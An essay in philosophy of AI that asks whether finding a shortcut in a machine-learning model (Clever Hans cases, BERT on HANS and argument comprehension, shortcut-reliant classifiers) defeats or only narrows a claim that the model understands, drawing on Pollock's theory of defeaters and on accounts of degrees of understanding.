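# Does discovering a shortcut defeat an attribution of understanding, or only narrow it?

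## What a shortcut is and what it might do to a claim of understanding

A machine-learning system may sort X-rays or answer exam questions so well that people credit it with understanding the subject, until someone finds that it was relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Psychologists saw the same thing much earlier in animals, most famously in Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the movements of the people who questioned him. Whether a shortcut defeats the claim of understanding or only narrows it depends partly on the evidence and partly on what understanding is, so two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether the system understands.

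Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network reached 100% accuracy on these pictures and did very well on new ones of the same sort. Its accuracy fell to 51.0%, where chance is 50%, on pictures in which position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

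In this example, position is the cue and "top right or bottom left means star" is the shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that gets the usual cases right by using a feature that accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right. A genuine strategy uses the features that do make the answer right, such as the shape's outline here or the numbers in a sum. "Heuristic" is a broader word for any easy rule of thumb that is often right. Every shortcut is a heuristic, but someone who estimates 398 + 204 by adding 400 and 200 is using a heuristic that isn't a shortcut, because the estimate still comes from the numbers that determine the answer.

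Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut slightly differently, by its results, as a rule that does well on test data that resemble the training data and fails on data that don't. The two definitions mostly pick out the same rules but differ in unusual cases. A pupil who adds properly but loses track of the carrying in twelve-digit sums fails on unfamiliar cases without taking a shortcut. And if a rule depends on a cue that in practice always accompanies the answer, it is a shortcut even though nobody will see it fail.

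People can also disagree about which feature makes an answer right. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended feature, and *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that position and shape both solve the problem the network faced, so there was no reason to expect it to use shape rather than position. There is much less room for disagreement in medicine. One of their real examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan. The token doesn't cause pneumonia, but it helped the classifier predict it because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have the disease.

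### Why the usual test can't tell

The standard way to test such a system is to shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. The test pictures then come from the same source as the training pictures, and their stars sit in the same corners. If a rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same label to every picture the source can produce, they will label the same share of test pictures correctly, however large the test is. A test could distinguish the rules only by including a picture on which they disagree, and this source never produces one.

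Geirhos and colleagues point out that a third rule, counting white pixels, fits just as well, since the moons are smaller than the stars. They also trained a second network on the same pictures, a convolutional one whose design prevents it from going by position. It scored 100% in training and 100% on the test that had brought the first network down to chance, so two networks with the same perfect training record were doing different things. But that test only moved the shapes, and a moon stays smaller than a star wherever it is placed, so the convolutional network could still have been counting pixels. To exclude that, a tester has to vary the size of the shapes.

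Shortcuts also occur in recent, leading models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) when the researchers left the images out. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues, however, that today's language models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics, whereas earlier ones in many cases relied on heuristics that could mislead them. That claim is compatible with today's models still relying on shallow heuristics a good deal.

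### What the claim of understanding adds

When we say that a system understands a subject, we claim that its answers depend on the features of the subject that determine what is correct, and not only that they have been right so far. Such answers would stay right in new cases and fit together across related questions. Philosophers disagree about which part of this is central, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the word "understanding" has no agreed rigorous definition. On any of these readings, though, the claim also covers cases nobody has tried.

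Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use the example of a doctor to show why people need the extra claim. She has a puzzling patient and a model that scored 95% on a diagnosis benchmark, but the model could have got that score by relying heavily on shortcuts. She might look instead at how the model has done on similar cases. But which cases count as similar depends on what disease the patient has, and that is what she is asking the model. To trust the answer, she needs some idea of how the model reaches it, which she can't get from its record alone.

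We normally attribute understanding by inferring from right answers that the process behind them would keep producing right answers. Finding a shortcut bears on that inference, and epistemologists have had terms for this since the early 1970s.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The vocabulary of defeat comes from the philosopher John Pollock. Most of the reasons people have for their beliefs are defeasible, meaning that they are good enough to rely on until further information takes away their force. That information is called a defeater, and it can work in two ways. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives an example. Suppose you read on a news site that a public official got a witness to lie under oath, and you believe it. If you then learn that two major newspapers have independently reported that the official did no such thing, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to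 think the belief false. If you learn instead that the site's reporters relied on a single anonymous source with a personal interest in the story, you have an undercutting defeater, which takes away your reason for thinking the official guilty without giving you a reason to think the official innocent.

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defines the two kinds of defeater more exactly. Where P is a defeasible reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that P would be true only if Q were true. His example is an object that looks red under red lights. The lighting undercuts the inference from "looks red" to "is red", but it is no evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

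Let P be "the network labelled every ordinary test picture correctly" and Q be "the network tells stars from moons by their shape". Somebody who notices that the stars always sit in the same two corners has an undercutter before running any further test, because P could easily be true without Q. The network's score of 51.0% on the rearranged pictures is also a reason to deny Q. McGrath allows that a single fact can rebut and undercut at once, and this score seems to do both, because it is evidence that the network doesn't grasp shape and it shows that the network could get a perfect ordinary score without doing so.

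The convolutional network is a warning because the same flaw in the training pictures undercuts the same inference about it, even though the claim may very well be true in that case.

Epistemologists still disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon objected to Pollock that an undercutter has force only in combination with a view about what one's own belief is based on. McGrath thinks Pollock's account is roughly right for beliefs inferred from other beliefs but has trouble with the rest, such as those that come straight from perception. The dispute makes little difference here. People who credit a network with understanding because of a test score have inferred the understanding from the score, and they generally know that they have, so a shortcut can undercut their attribution on either Pollock's or Sturgeon's account.

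Pollock came to think that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion may still lower its degree of justification, and McGrath also counts a loss of support as defeat in the strict sense. Losing support is easy to confuse with narrowing. Someone who was 95% sure that a network recognises stars, and is now 60% sure, has lost confidence in the claim without narrowing it. To narrow an attribution is to replace it with a weaker one of the same kind, which one can hold with complete confidence. The weaker attribution covers fewer cases or fewer aspects of the matter, or ascribes a lower degree of understanding.

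### Five possible verdicts

At worst, discovering a shortcut shows that the attribution was false, which is called rebutting defeat. This seems right for the claim that the fully connected network relies on shape, since its accuracy fell to chance as soon as position stopped helping.

Often the evidence supports only the milder conclusion that the grounds for the attribution are gone and the question is open again. This is undercutting defeat, and the image benchmarks are an example. Besides testing the leading models without images, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore very poor evidence that a system can read X-rays. But this doesn't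 show that the leading models can't read them. Their accuracy on the six benchmarks rose when the researchers restored the images, though the gain was smaller than the accuracy they had reached without them. The paper's subtitle calls visual understanding an illusion, but these figures establish only that the scores were no proof of understanding.

The attribution may also be narrowed, surviving in a weaker form. This verdict is especially natural if understanding comes in degrees. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a plausible example involving CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with text. A classifier built on CLIP sorted pictures into eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. The researchers found that CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo printed in the corner. When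 they put a logo on every picture, so that it no longer helped distinguish the trucks, accuracy dropped to 80.5%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. The classifier could evidently still tell trucks apart without the cue. It therefore seems fair to say that the system recognises trucks, only less well than its score suggested, provided the remaining 80.5% doesn't rest on another cue nobody has found yet.

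However, restricting a claim to fewer cases leaves a narrower claim of the same kind only if the right answer still varies among those cases. The same researchers built a COVID-19 detector from 2,597 chest X-rays in an archive collected between 1992 and 2015 and 535 in a newer collection made for COVID research. It got every archive picture right, but raised a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID in the newer collection. The claim that it detects COVID can't be narrowed to "it detects COVID reliably in the archive pictures", because the archive predates the disease and contains no case of it. A system could get all of those pictures right just by recognising where they came from.

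Sometimes discovering a shortcut reveals a different ability. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the performance disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues heard the story by personal communication, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. Telling paints apart by smell is a real skill, but it isn't a small amount of colour vision, so the discovery defeats the original attribution and replaces it with one of another kind. The pneumonia classifier looks similar, because it was very good at recognising which hospital a scan came from.

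Whether a shortcut reveals a different ability or a lesser one depends a good deal on how people worded the first attribution. The discovery about the paint shows that "The rats can see these colours" is wrong, but "The rats can tell these walls apart" remains true, and the discovery only explains how they did it. This is hardest to settle in the case of Clever Hans.

Finally, the attribution may stand unchanged because the failure had some other cause. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the usual definitions: competence is the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* uses the distinction to ask when a machine's odd failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and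 when they are superficial. Suppose the rearranged stars and moons had been so close to the edge of the picture that half of each shape was missing. A network that went by shape might then have scored badly too, because the shapes were cut off. Such an explanation leaves the attribution unchanged only if the failure is the sole evidence for a shortcut, and is not enough once someone has shown independently that the system was using the cue.

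## The case that a shortcut defeats the attribution

The harshest conclusion about a system found to use a shortcut is that it never understood the subject at all. On this view, the shortcut produced the right answers as well as the wrong ones, so the wrong answers don't reveal a gap in an otherwise real understanding.

### Right answers from the wrong process

One reason for this view is that understanding seems to depend on how a system produces its answers, as well as on whether they are right. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation about anything without thinking about any of it.

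Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if its typed conversation is as sensible as a person's. If the test lasts an hour, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers who write and store enough conversations to cover anything the judge might type, all of them with the machine's side making sense. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints its next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth, and it does nothing but repeat this process until the hour ends.

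The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Whatever intelligence the conversation displays belongs to the programmers, who worked out sensible replies beforehand. Whether the judge asks for a sum or for advice, the machine looks up a line instead of adding or weighing anything up.

Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge typed only twenty remarks, each chosen from a thousand, the programmers would have to store 10<sup>60</sup> conversations. Block accepted this but thought it made no difference, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were only sensible behaviour, the machine would be intelligent if it existed, and it seems clear that it wouldn't be.

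The machine in this example never makes a mistake, which suggests that eventual failure isn't the only problem with a shortcut. A classifier that detects pneumonia by the metal token on the scan would not understand X-rays any better if every patient at that hospital happened to have pneumonia.

But Block's argument establishes only that right answers aren't enough for understanding. It doesn't establish which processes are good enough, and most shortcuts involve more than matching a question against a list. To extend the argument from Block's machine to an ordinary neural network, one needs a further reason to think that the network also uses the wrong kind of process.

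### When the cue is enough to explain the score

We credit a system with understanding partly because we can't see how else it could have got the answers right. If someone then finds that a shortcut explains those answers, we no longer need understanding to explain them.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) provides a clear example. It studies how BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, performs on a test of whether a system can follow an argument. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidates for the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. One candidate is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the other is that they all do. Only the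 first makes the reason support the claim. BERT chose correctly 77% of the time in its best run. Guessing would give 50%, and people without training averaged just under 80%.

Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because the questions seem to require knowledge about things like monopolies and search engines that nobody had supplied. They noticed that the correct warrant contained "not" more often than the wrong one. So they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71% even though it had no argument to follow. Its best score was 75% with the reason added, and 73% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao added those gains of four and two points to the 71, got 77, and said that cues accounted for all of BERT's performance.

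That sum is suggestive but not proof, because the best scores of separately trained models needn't add up in this way, and a model that sees the whole question may not use the cues that a model without the claim and the reason is forced to use. The next experiment provides much better evidence. For every question, Niven and Kao made a mirror image by negating the claim, so that the other warrant became the correct one. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of warrants now occurred twice, with opposite answers, so no rule based only on the warrants could score above 50%. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension."

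This is an argument from superfluity. According to Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, such an argument needs a rival explanation that is both incompatible with understanding and better than it. They think the popular versions, that a language model is only multiplying matrices or only predicting the next word, fail. An account of what someone's neurons are doing isn't obviously incompatible with an account of her reasons. And "it predicts the next word" fits anything a model might print, so we can't use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

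A cue does better on both counts. "BERT relies on the wording of the warrants" and "BERT works out which warrant supports the claim" are rival explanations of the same answer. They predict different scores on the mirrored questions, and BERT's score matched the first prediction.

However, a cue makes understanding superfluous only to the extent that it explains the success, and the word "not" explains rather little. It separates the two warrants in 64% of the questions, and in those it points to the right one 61% of the time. Someone who followed it and guessed the rest would score about 57% overall, and only about 52% on the test questions, where "not" was a poorer guide. BERT must have used many other cues, and Niven and Kao identified only some of them, but their mirrored questions make every cue in the warrants useless, including any that nobody has found.

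Few tests allow that. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) describes a BERT model that scored highly on logic problems by using their statistical features, and argues that such features can be so numerous and complicated that they are very hard to remove from the training data. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Mitchell and Krakauer go further. They think any test of a very large model might contain correlations complex enough to allow a nearly perfect score without humanlike understanding. But they also ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations spurious or the solutions shortcuts. A critic who explains every success by some cue that nobody has found has no stronger an argument than the critic who says that it's all matrix multiplication.

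### Carrying over to new cases

The most common argument that a shortcut defeats the attribution is that understanding should carry over to new cases. Someone who understands addition can add two numbers she has never seen together. Mitchell and Krakauer mention several such abilities that people expect understanding to bring, such as applying a concept to new instances, transferring knowledge to new situations and reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different.

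Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument the robustness strategy and introduce it with a story about a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has learned the operations, and is then surprised to hear that on other instructors' tests the student does no better than chance. Perhaps the student is cheating, or perhaps the tutor keeps reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the reasoning goes like this:

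1. If the model has a certain ability, it should do reliably well on every type of task for which that ability is sufficient.
2. There is a task of that type on which the model fails.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion gives us reason to be less confident that the model has the ability. It doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, though people often use it as if it did.

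McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) carried out probably the best-known test of this sort in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The task was natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence implies another. Researchers usually trained systems for it on MNLI, a collection of some 390,000 sentence pairs written largely by online workers. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the systems were simply answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first. Among the training pairs to which this rule applied, it was right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times. For example, the rule gives the right answer that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but also the wrong answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies it.

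They built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The rule is right for half of them and wrong for the other half. HANS covers plain word overlap and two narrower versions of the rule. In the first, the answer is yes if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". In the other, the answer is yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept".

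BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the pairs right where the rule gave the right answer, and 4% to 16% where the rule gave the wrong one. Three other models got 1% to 11% right where the rule was wrong. Guessing would get about half of these pairs right, so a model that scores 4% must be following something that reliably gives the wrong answer.

People also found HANS difficult, but in a different way. After McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 online workers for failing simple control questions, the remaining 95 averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so the rule probably didn't cause their mistakes.

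### How later models do

These results are for models from 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained BERT in the standard way and got scores that were, if anything, lower. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight larger models on HANS pairs, and their scores varied widely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

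| Model | Overlapping words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| BERT, trained again (*UNMASK*) | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B (Yuan and colleagues) | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Pro (Yuan and colleagues) | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 (Yuan and colleagues) | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

A model could do well on the first kind of pair just by usually answering no. Mistral 7B, for instance, got 96% on those pairs but only 54% on the matching pairs where the answer was yes. GPT-4 got about 96% of the matching pairs right too, so it wasn't just answering no. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old.

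Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested more recent models differently in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They deleted every noun from the questions, which often leaves a human reader unable to tell what the answer should be, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. The models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a harder collection written to fool strong models. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though this result rests on only 400 questions from each.

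So the cues in MNLI are still there, and recent models can use them. But this doesn't show that the models rely on them when the nouns are in place. On intact ANLI questions, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-4o all scored between 71% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Defining a concept and using it

Understanding can carry over to new tasks as well as new sentences. Someone who understands a concept should be able to both define it and use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can.

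Mancoridis and colleagues start by asking why exams work on people. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. They use "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that only a person with the right concept could answer correctly. A model might misunderstand in ways that no human does. It could then answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong, which they call potemkin understanding.

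Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, subject to certain conditions, the models failed 40% of the time, and they failed equally often when asked to edit one. When they had to judge whether a given example fitted the concept, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where guessing counts as 1, which means they got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own lines didn't rhyme.

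This study explains why the inference from a good exam result to understanding can fail. The inference depends on an assumption about who is taking the exam, and a model may not satisfy it. The study isn't strictly about shortcuts, because nobody identified a cue in it.

The paper by Mancoridis and colleagues is less convincing as a demonstration that the models don't understand the concepts. They treat a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid uses, and they call the correct function *f\**. A model has potemkin understanding if *f* agrees with *f\** on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Because a single mistake outside the keystone is enough to meet this definition, it can't describe a model as understanding haikus fairly well. As evidence that people would do better, they give examples of mistakes that nobody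 who understood the concept would make. A human score on the same tasks would have been more persuasive.

The models also differed a great deal on a further check, in which the researchers had each one produce an example and then judge, in a separate query, whether it was a good one. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03. It's hard to see how one verdict about language models could fit both.

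One possible reply is that a model's solution may be general even if it differs from the human one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* had warned a year earlier against assuming otherwise, and Grzankowski and colleagues repeat the warning. It has limited force here because it concerns models that do at least as well as people, and these models were getting the answers wrong.

### A model that ignored its instructions

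A more recent study is closer to the story of the arithmetic student. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on records of psychological experiments to predict participants' choices, and its makers reported that it predicted them well across 160 experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether it understands the instructions given to participants. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with one that said to always answer J.

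Centaur didn't obey and kept predicting the participants' real choices, outperforming the specialised models that psychologists had built for the tasks on all four. It also beat those models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted, and on two when it was given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding infer that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

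The results with missing text do undercut the claim that Centaur predicts well because it understands the task. The result with the order to answer J is weaker evidence, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record after the order still showed the participant making other choices. A sensible person reading it would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order, and would predict accordingly. Centaur also did significantly better on every task with the original instructions, which Liu and Ding interpret as a sign that it is still sensitive to context.

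### What a failure leaves open

Grzankowski and colleagues raise this problem for the robustness strategy in general, arguing that a failure may have a better explanation than a missing ability. Their example is the trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than an inability to count. They add that people also make predictable mistakes about things they understand.

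Something similar may be true of BERT on HANS. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which it could hardly do without telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably had this information but that MNLI didn't make clear how to apply it. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score on every part of HANS rose to 100%.

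It seems too generous to conclude that BERT understood the grammar all along. People had credited it with working out what follows from a sentence, and information that plays no part in its answers doesn't help with that. The overlap rule also explains both BERT's successes and its failures on HANS, where it got nearly everything right on one half and nearly everything wrong on the other. The strawberry case is different, because the chunks explain why a model miscounts but don't explain any of its successes.

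It is also unclear how new a test has to be. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss stories that test whether a model can keep track of a character's false belief. If a tester only changes the names, a model may succeed by remembering a similar story. But if the test has to be really unfamiliar, people might do badly too, since they also rely on having met similar problems before. The result can also depend on which new cases are chosen. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with some kinds of sentence held back, it improved from 8% to 84% on one kind it hadn't seen, pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors". But it got worse on another kind. Before the retraining, it always correctly classified "The authors were supported by the tourists" as implying "The tourists supported the authors". Afterwards it never did, probably because all the passive sentences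 in the new material had "no" as the answer.

There is a fairly good answer to this objection when someone has found a shortcut. The test only has to separate the cue from the right answer, as with the stars and moons. HANS does this with ordinary sentences about actors and judges. New questions alone may not help at all. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 questions that no model could have seen, based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the imitations than on the other questions, because the imitations contained the old cues.

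The objection about how finely to divide up abilities is harder to answer. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate it with belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine without feelings has no beliefs, but if we drop enough requirements, a chess program has them. Similarly, "BERT understands sentences", "BERT can tell what follows from a sentence" and "BERT can tell who did what to whom" are different claims, and its 0% score on sentences with swapped subjects and objects counts most heavily against the last. On sentences that begin with "if" or "unless", it recognized about half the time that the clause after that word needn't be true.

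A defender of the model can always pick an ability that the failures don't affect, and a critic can always define the ability so demandingly that any mistake disproves it. The fairest policy is to hold both to what they claimed before they saw the failures. The name of the test sometimes makes this easy. Mitchell and Krakauer observe that giving a test a name like "reading comprehension" or "general language understanding" presupposes that doing well on it requires humanlike understanding.

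### Doubting and denying

None of these objections does much to weaken the claim that a shortcut undercuts an attribution of understanding. In Niven and Kao's study, BERT scored 71% with no argument to follow. That was enough to undercut the attribution, even if BERT didn't use the same cues when it saw the whole question, or had some understanding that the test failed to reveal.

How much doubt should remain depends on what else supports the attribution. If the arithmetic student's tutor has also watched the student work through unfamiliar sums at the blackboard, the bad results elsewhere are puzzling, but she still has some reason to think the student understands arithmetic. If she had only the test scores, she now has no more reason to think so than she did before the test.

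Denying that a system understands takes much more. The cue has to explain the system's successes as well as its failures, no other obstacle can explain the failures, and the critic has to have said beforehand which ability is in question. The BERT models of 2019 nearly meet these conditions, but only with the particular training they had received. Niven and Kao's model had learned from just 1,210 examples, and McCoy and colleagues' model did perfectly on HANS once its training data changed. Anyone who had concluded from HANS that language models can't do this kind of inference would have been wrong about GPT-4 four years later.

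Block's machine is different because we know everything about how it works, so we don't have to infer its lack of understanding from its mistakes. To deny understanding to a real model on the same grounds, we would have to know far more about its inner workings than we could learn from a test score, including whether it has a genuine strategy alongside the shortcut.

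## The case that a shortcut narrows the attribution

People usually treat understanding as a matter of degree. A medical student understands the kidney better in her third year than in her first, but her first-year mistakes don't show that she understood nothing. If machine understanding also comes in degrees, a shortcut may show only that a system understands less than people thought, and people should work out how much less.

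### What comes in degrees

In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) says everyone accepts that understanding comes in degrees, though most philosophers write mainly about what it takes to have it outright. He examines understanding a whole topic, such as climate change or the First World War, rather than understanding why one particular thing happened.

Understanding of a topic can vary in how much it covers and in how well a person grasps the connections within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) starts from the idea that when people understand, they grasp connections of some kind, and it quotes Jonathan Kvanvig on "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information. Two students may know the same facts about the war, but only one of them can work out what might have happened if Britain had stayed neutral.

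Understanding can also vary in accuracy, though philosophers disagree about how much it needs. Kvanvig thinks it has to be true to the facts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists weaker and more moderate versions of this requirement. Catherine Elgin rejects the requirement because scientists understand a great deal through models they know to be false. She compares such models to a paint sample, which can acquaint you with jonquil yellow even if it's slightly the wrong shade.

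Shortcuts leave things out, as scientific idealisations do, but scientists choose what to leave out. The ideal gas law ignores long-range forces between molecules, and Michael Strevens defends it by arguing that those forces make no difference to the behaviour it explains. That defence does not extend to a pneumonia classifier that relies on a metal token, because the classifier ignores the lungs.

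Kvanvig thinks understanding can be acquired by luck, but this does little to support attributing understanding to a system that uses a shortcut. He imagines a dyslexic reader of an error-filled history book who happens to misread every error as a truth. He thinks this reader could come to understand the history, though other philosophers disagree. She ends up with the right connections, even if by luck, whereas a system that uses a shortcut gets right answers from the wrong connections.

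Philosophers turn these dimensions into a scale in different ways. Kareem Khalifa measures understanding against a maximum of knowing the best explanation that science has to offer, while Christoph Kelp's maximum is complete and perfectly connected knowledge. Baumberger prefers not to fix a maximum. On his account, a person understands a topic by means of a theory to the degree that she can use the theory, that it fits the facts, and that she has good reason to accept it. To understand the topic by means of the theory at all, she must also be committed enough to it, meaning that she is disposed to use it when a relevant question comes up. Commitment beyond that doesn't improve her understanding.

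That last condition counts against some defences of machine understanding. By Baumberger's standard, a system wouldn't gain even a low degree of understanding from information it isn't disposed to use, such as the grammar that BERT probably had but didn't apply on HANS.

Baumberger's other conditions are less strict, because a system can do badly on one and well on another. He discusses a dispute about astronomers in the sixteenth century, when someone who followed Ptolemy and put the Earth at the centre could predict the planets' motions better than a follower of Copernicus. Daniel Wilkenfeld finds it implausible that the Ptolemaic astronomer understood the planets better, while Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers accept that she did. Baumberger thinks we should compare the two when their theories are equally easy to use and predict equally well. The Copernican then clearly understands the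 planets better, in his view, but he doesn't have to say that the Ptolemaic astronomer understood nothing.

A system that uses a shortcut is a bit like a Ptolemaic astronomer, since it predicts well from a wrong picture, but most shortcuts have less to do with their subject than Ptolemy's theory did. His theory was at least about the planets, whereas a rule that predicts pneumonia from metal tokens in X-rays isn't about pneumonia.

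Mitchell and Krakauer raise a different worry about using a single scale. They think human understanding works towards compact causal models, as when astronomers moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. Large statistical models might have another kind of understanding, suited to problems that need vast recorded knowledge. If so, it would be a mistake to call the machine's understanding a lower degree of ours, because it would differ in kind.

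### Understanding why something is so

Suppose a friend tells you that it's right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. You might believe her but only vaguely grasp how the second claim supports the first. According to Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, you wouldn't yet understand why it's right to give. You would also need what she calls cognitive control, the ability to manipulate the two claims and the relation between them.

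In practice, this means being able to draw conclusions and give explanations in actual and hypothetical cases. If you know that we owe help to the needy, you can conclude that giving is right, and if you start from the knowledge that giving is right, you can explain why. You can still do both when the details change, for instance when you learn that a charity spends its money on people who are already rich.

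A shortcut gives a system the conclusion without the reason, so the system fails when the details change. If understanding requires all the abilities associated with it, such a system doesn't understand. But people often have some of these abilities without the others. A child may be able to follow an explanation long before she can give one, and it seems natural to say that she partly understands.

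Philosophers disagree about how much someone must know to understand why something happened. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why, since she doesn't know how acid does this. Others reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook understands why her eyes are watering if she knows that it's because she is chopping onions, even if she knows no chemistry. A compromise is to say that she understands it only a little.

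The compromise works for the onions because the cook has found the real cause. Suppose another cook always has the radio on while she chops, and thinks the radio makes her eyes water. As long as she keeps to her habits, she can predict her tears just as well, but it would be odd to say she understands them a little. So understanding can be slight, but successful prediction doesn't guarantee even slight understanding.

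### A threshold that moves

We still ask whether someone understands climate change and expect a yes or a no. Baumberger thinks the context determines how good the person's understanding has to be for a yes. It also affects which dimension matters most. If people need reliable regional projections, a close match between the model and the climate may matter more than how easily someone can handle the model. In many classrooms, being able to handle the model easily may matter more.

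Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, also lets outright attributions vary with context, and models this on a well-known theory of knowledge. According to that theory, knowing something requires ruling out the relevant ways of being wrong, and context determines which ones are relevant. A zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without checking that it isn't a painted mule, unless the zoo has a reputation for painting mules.

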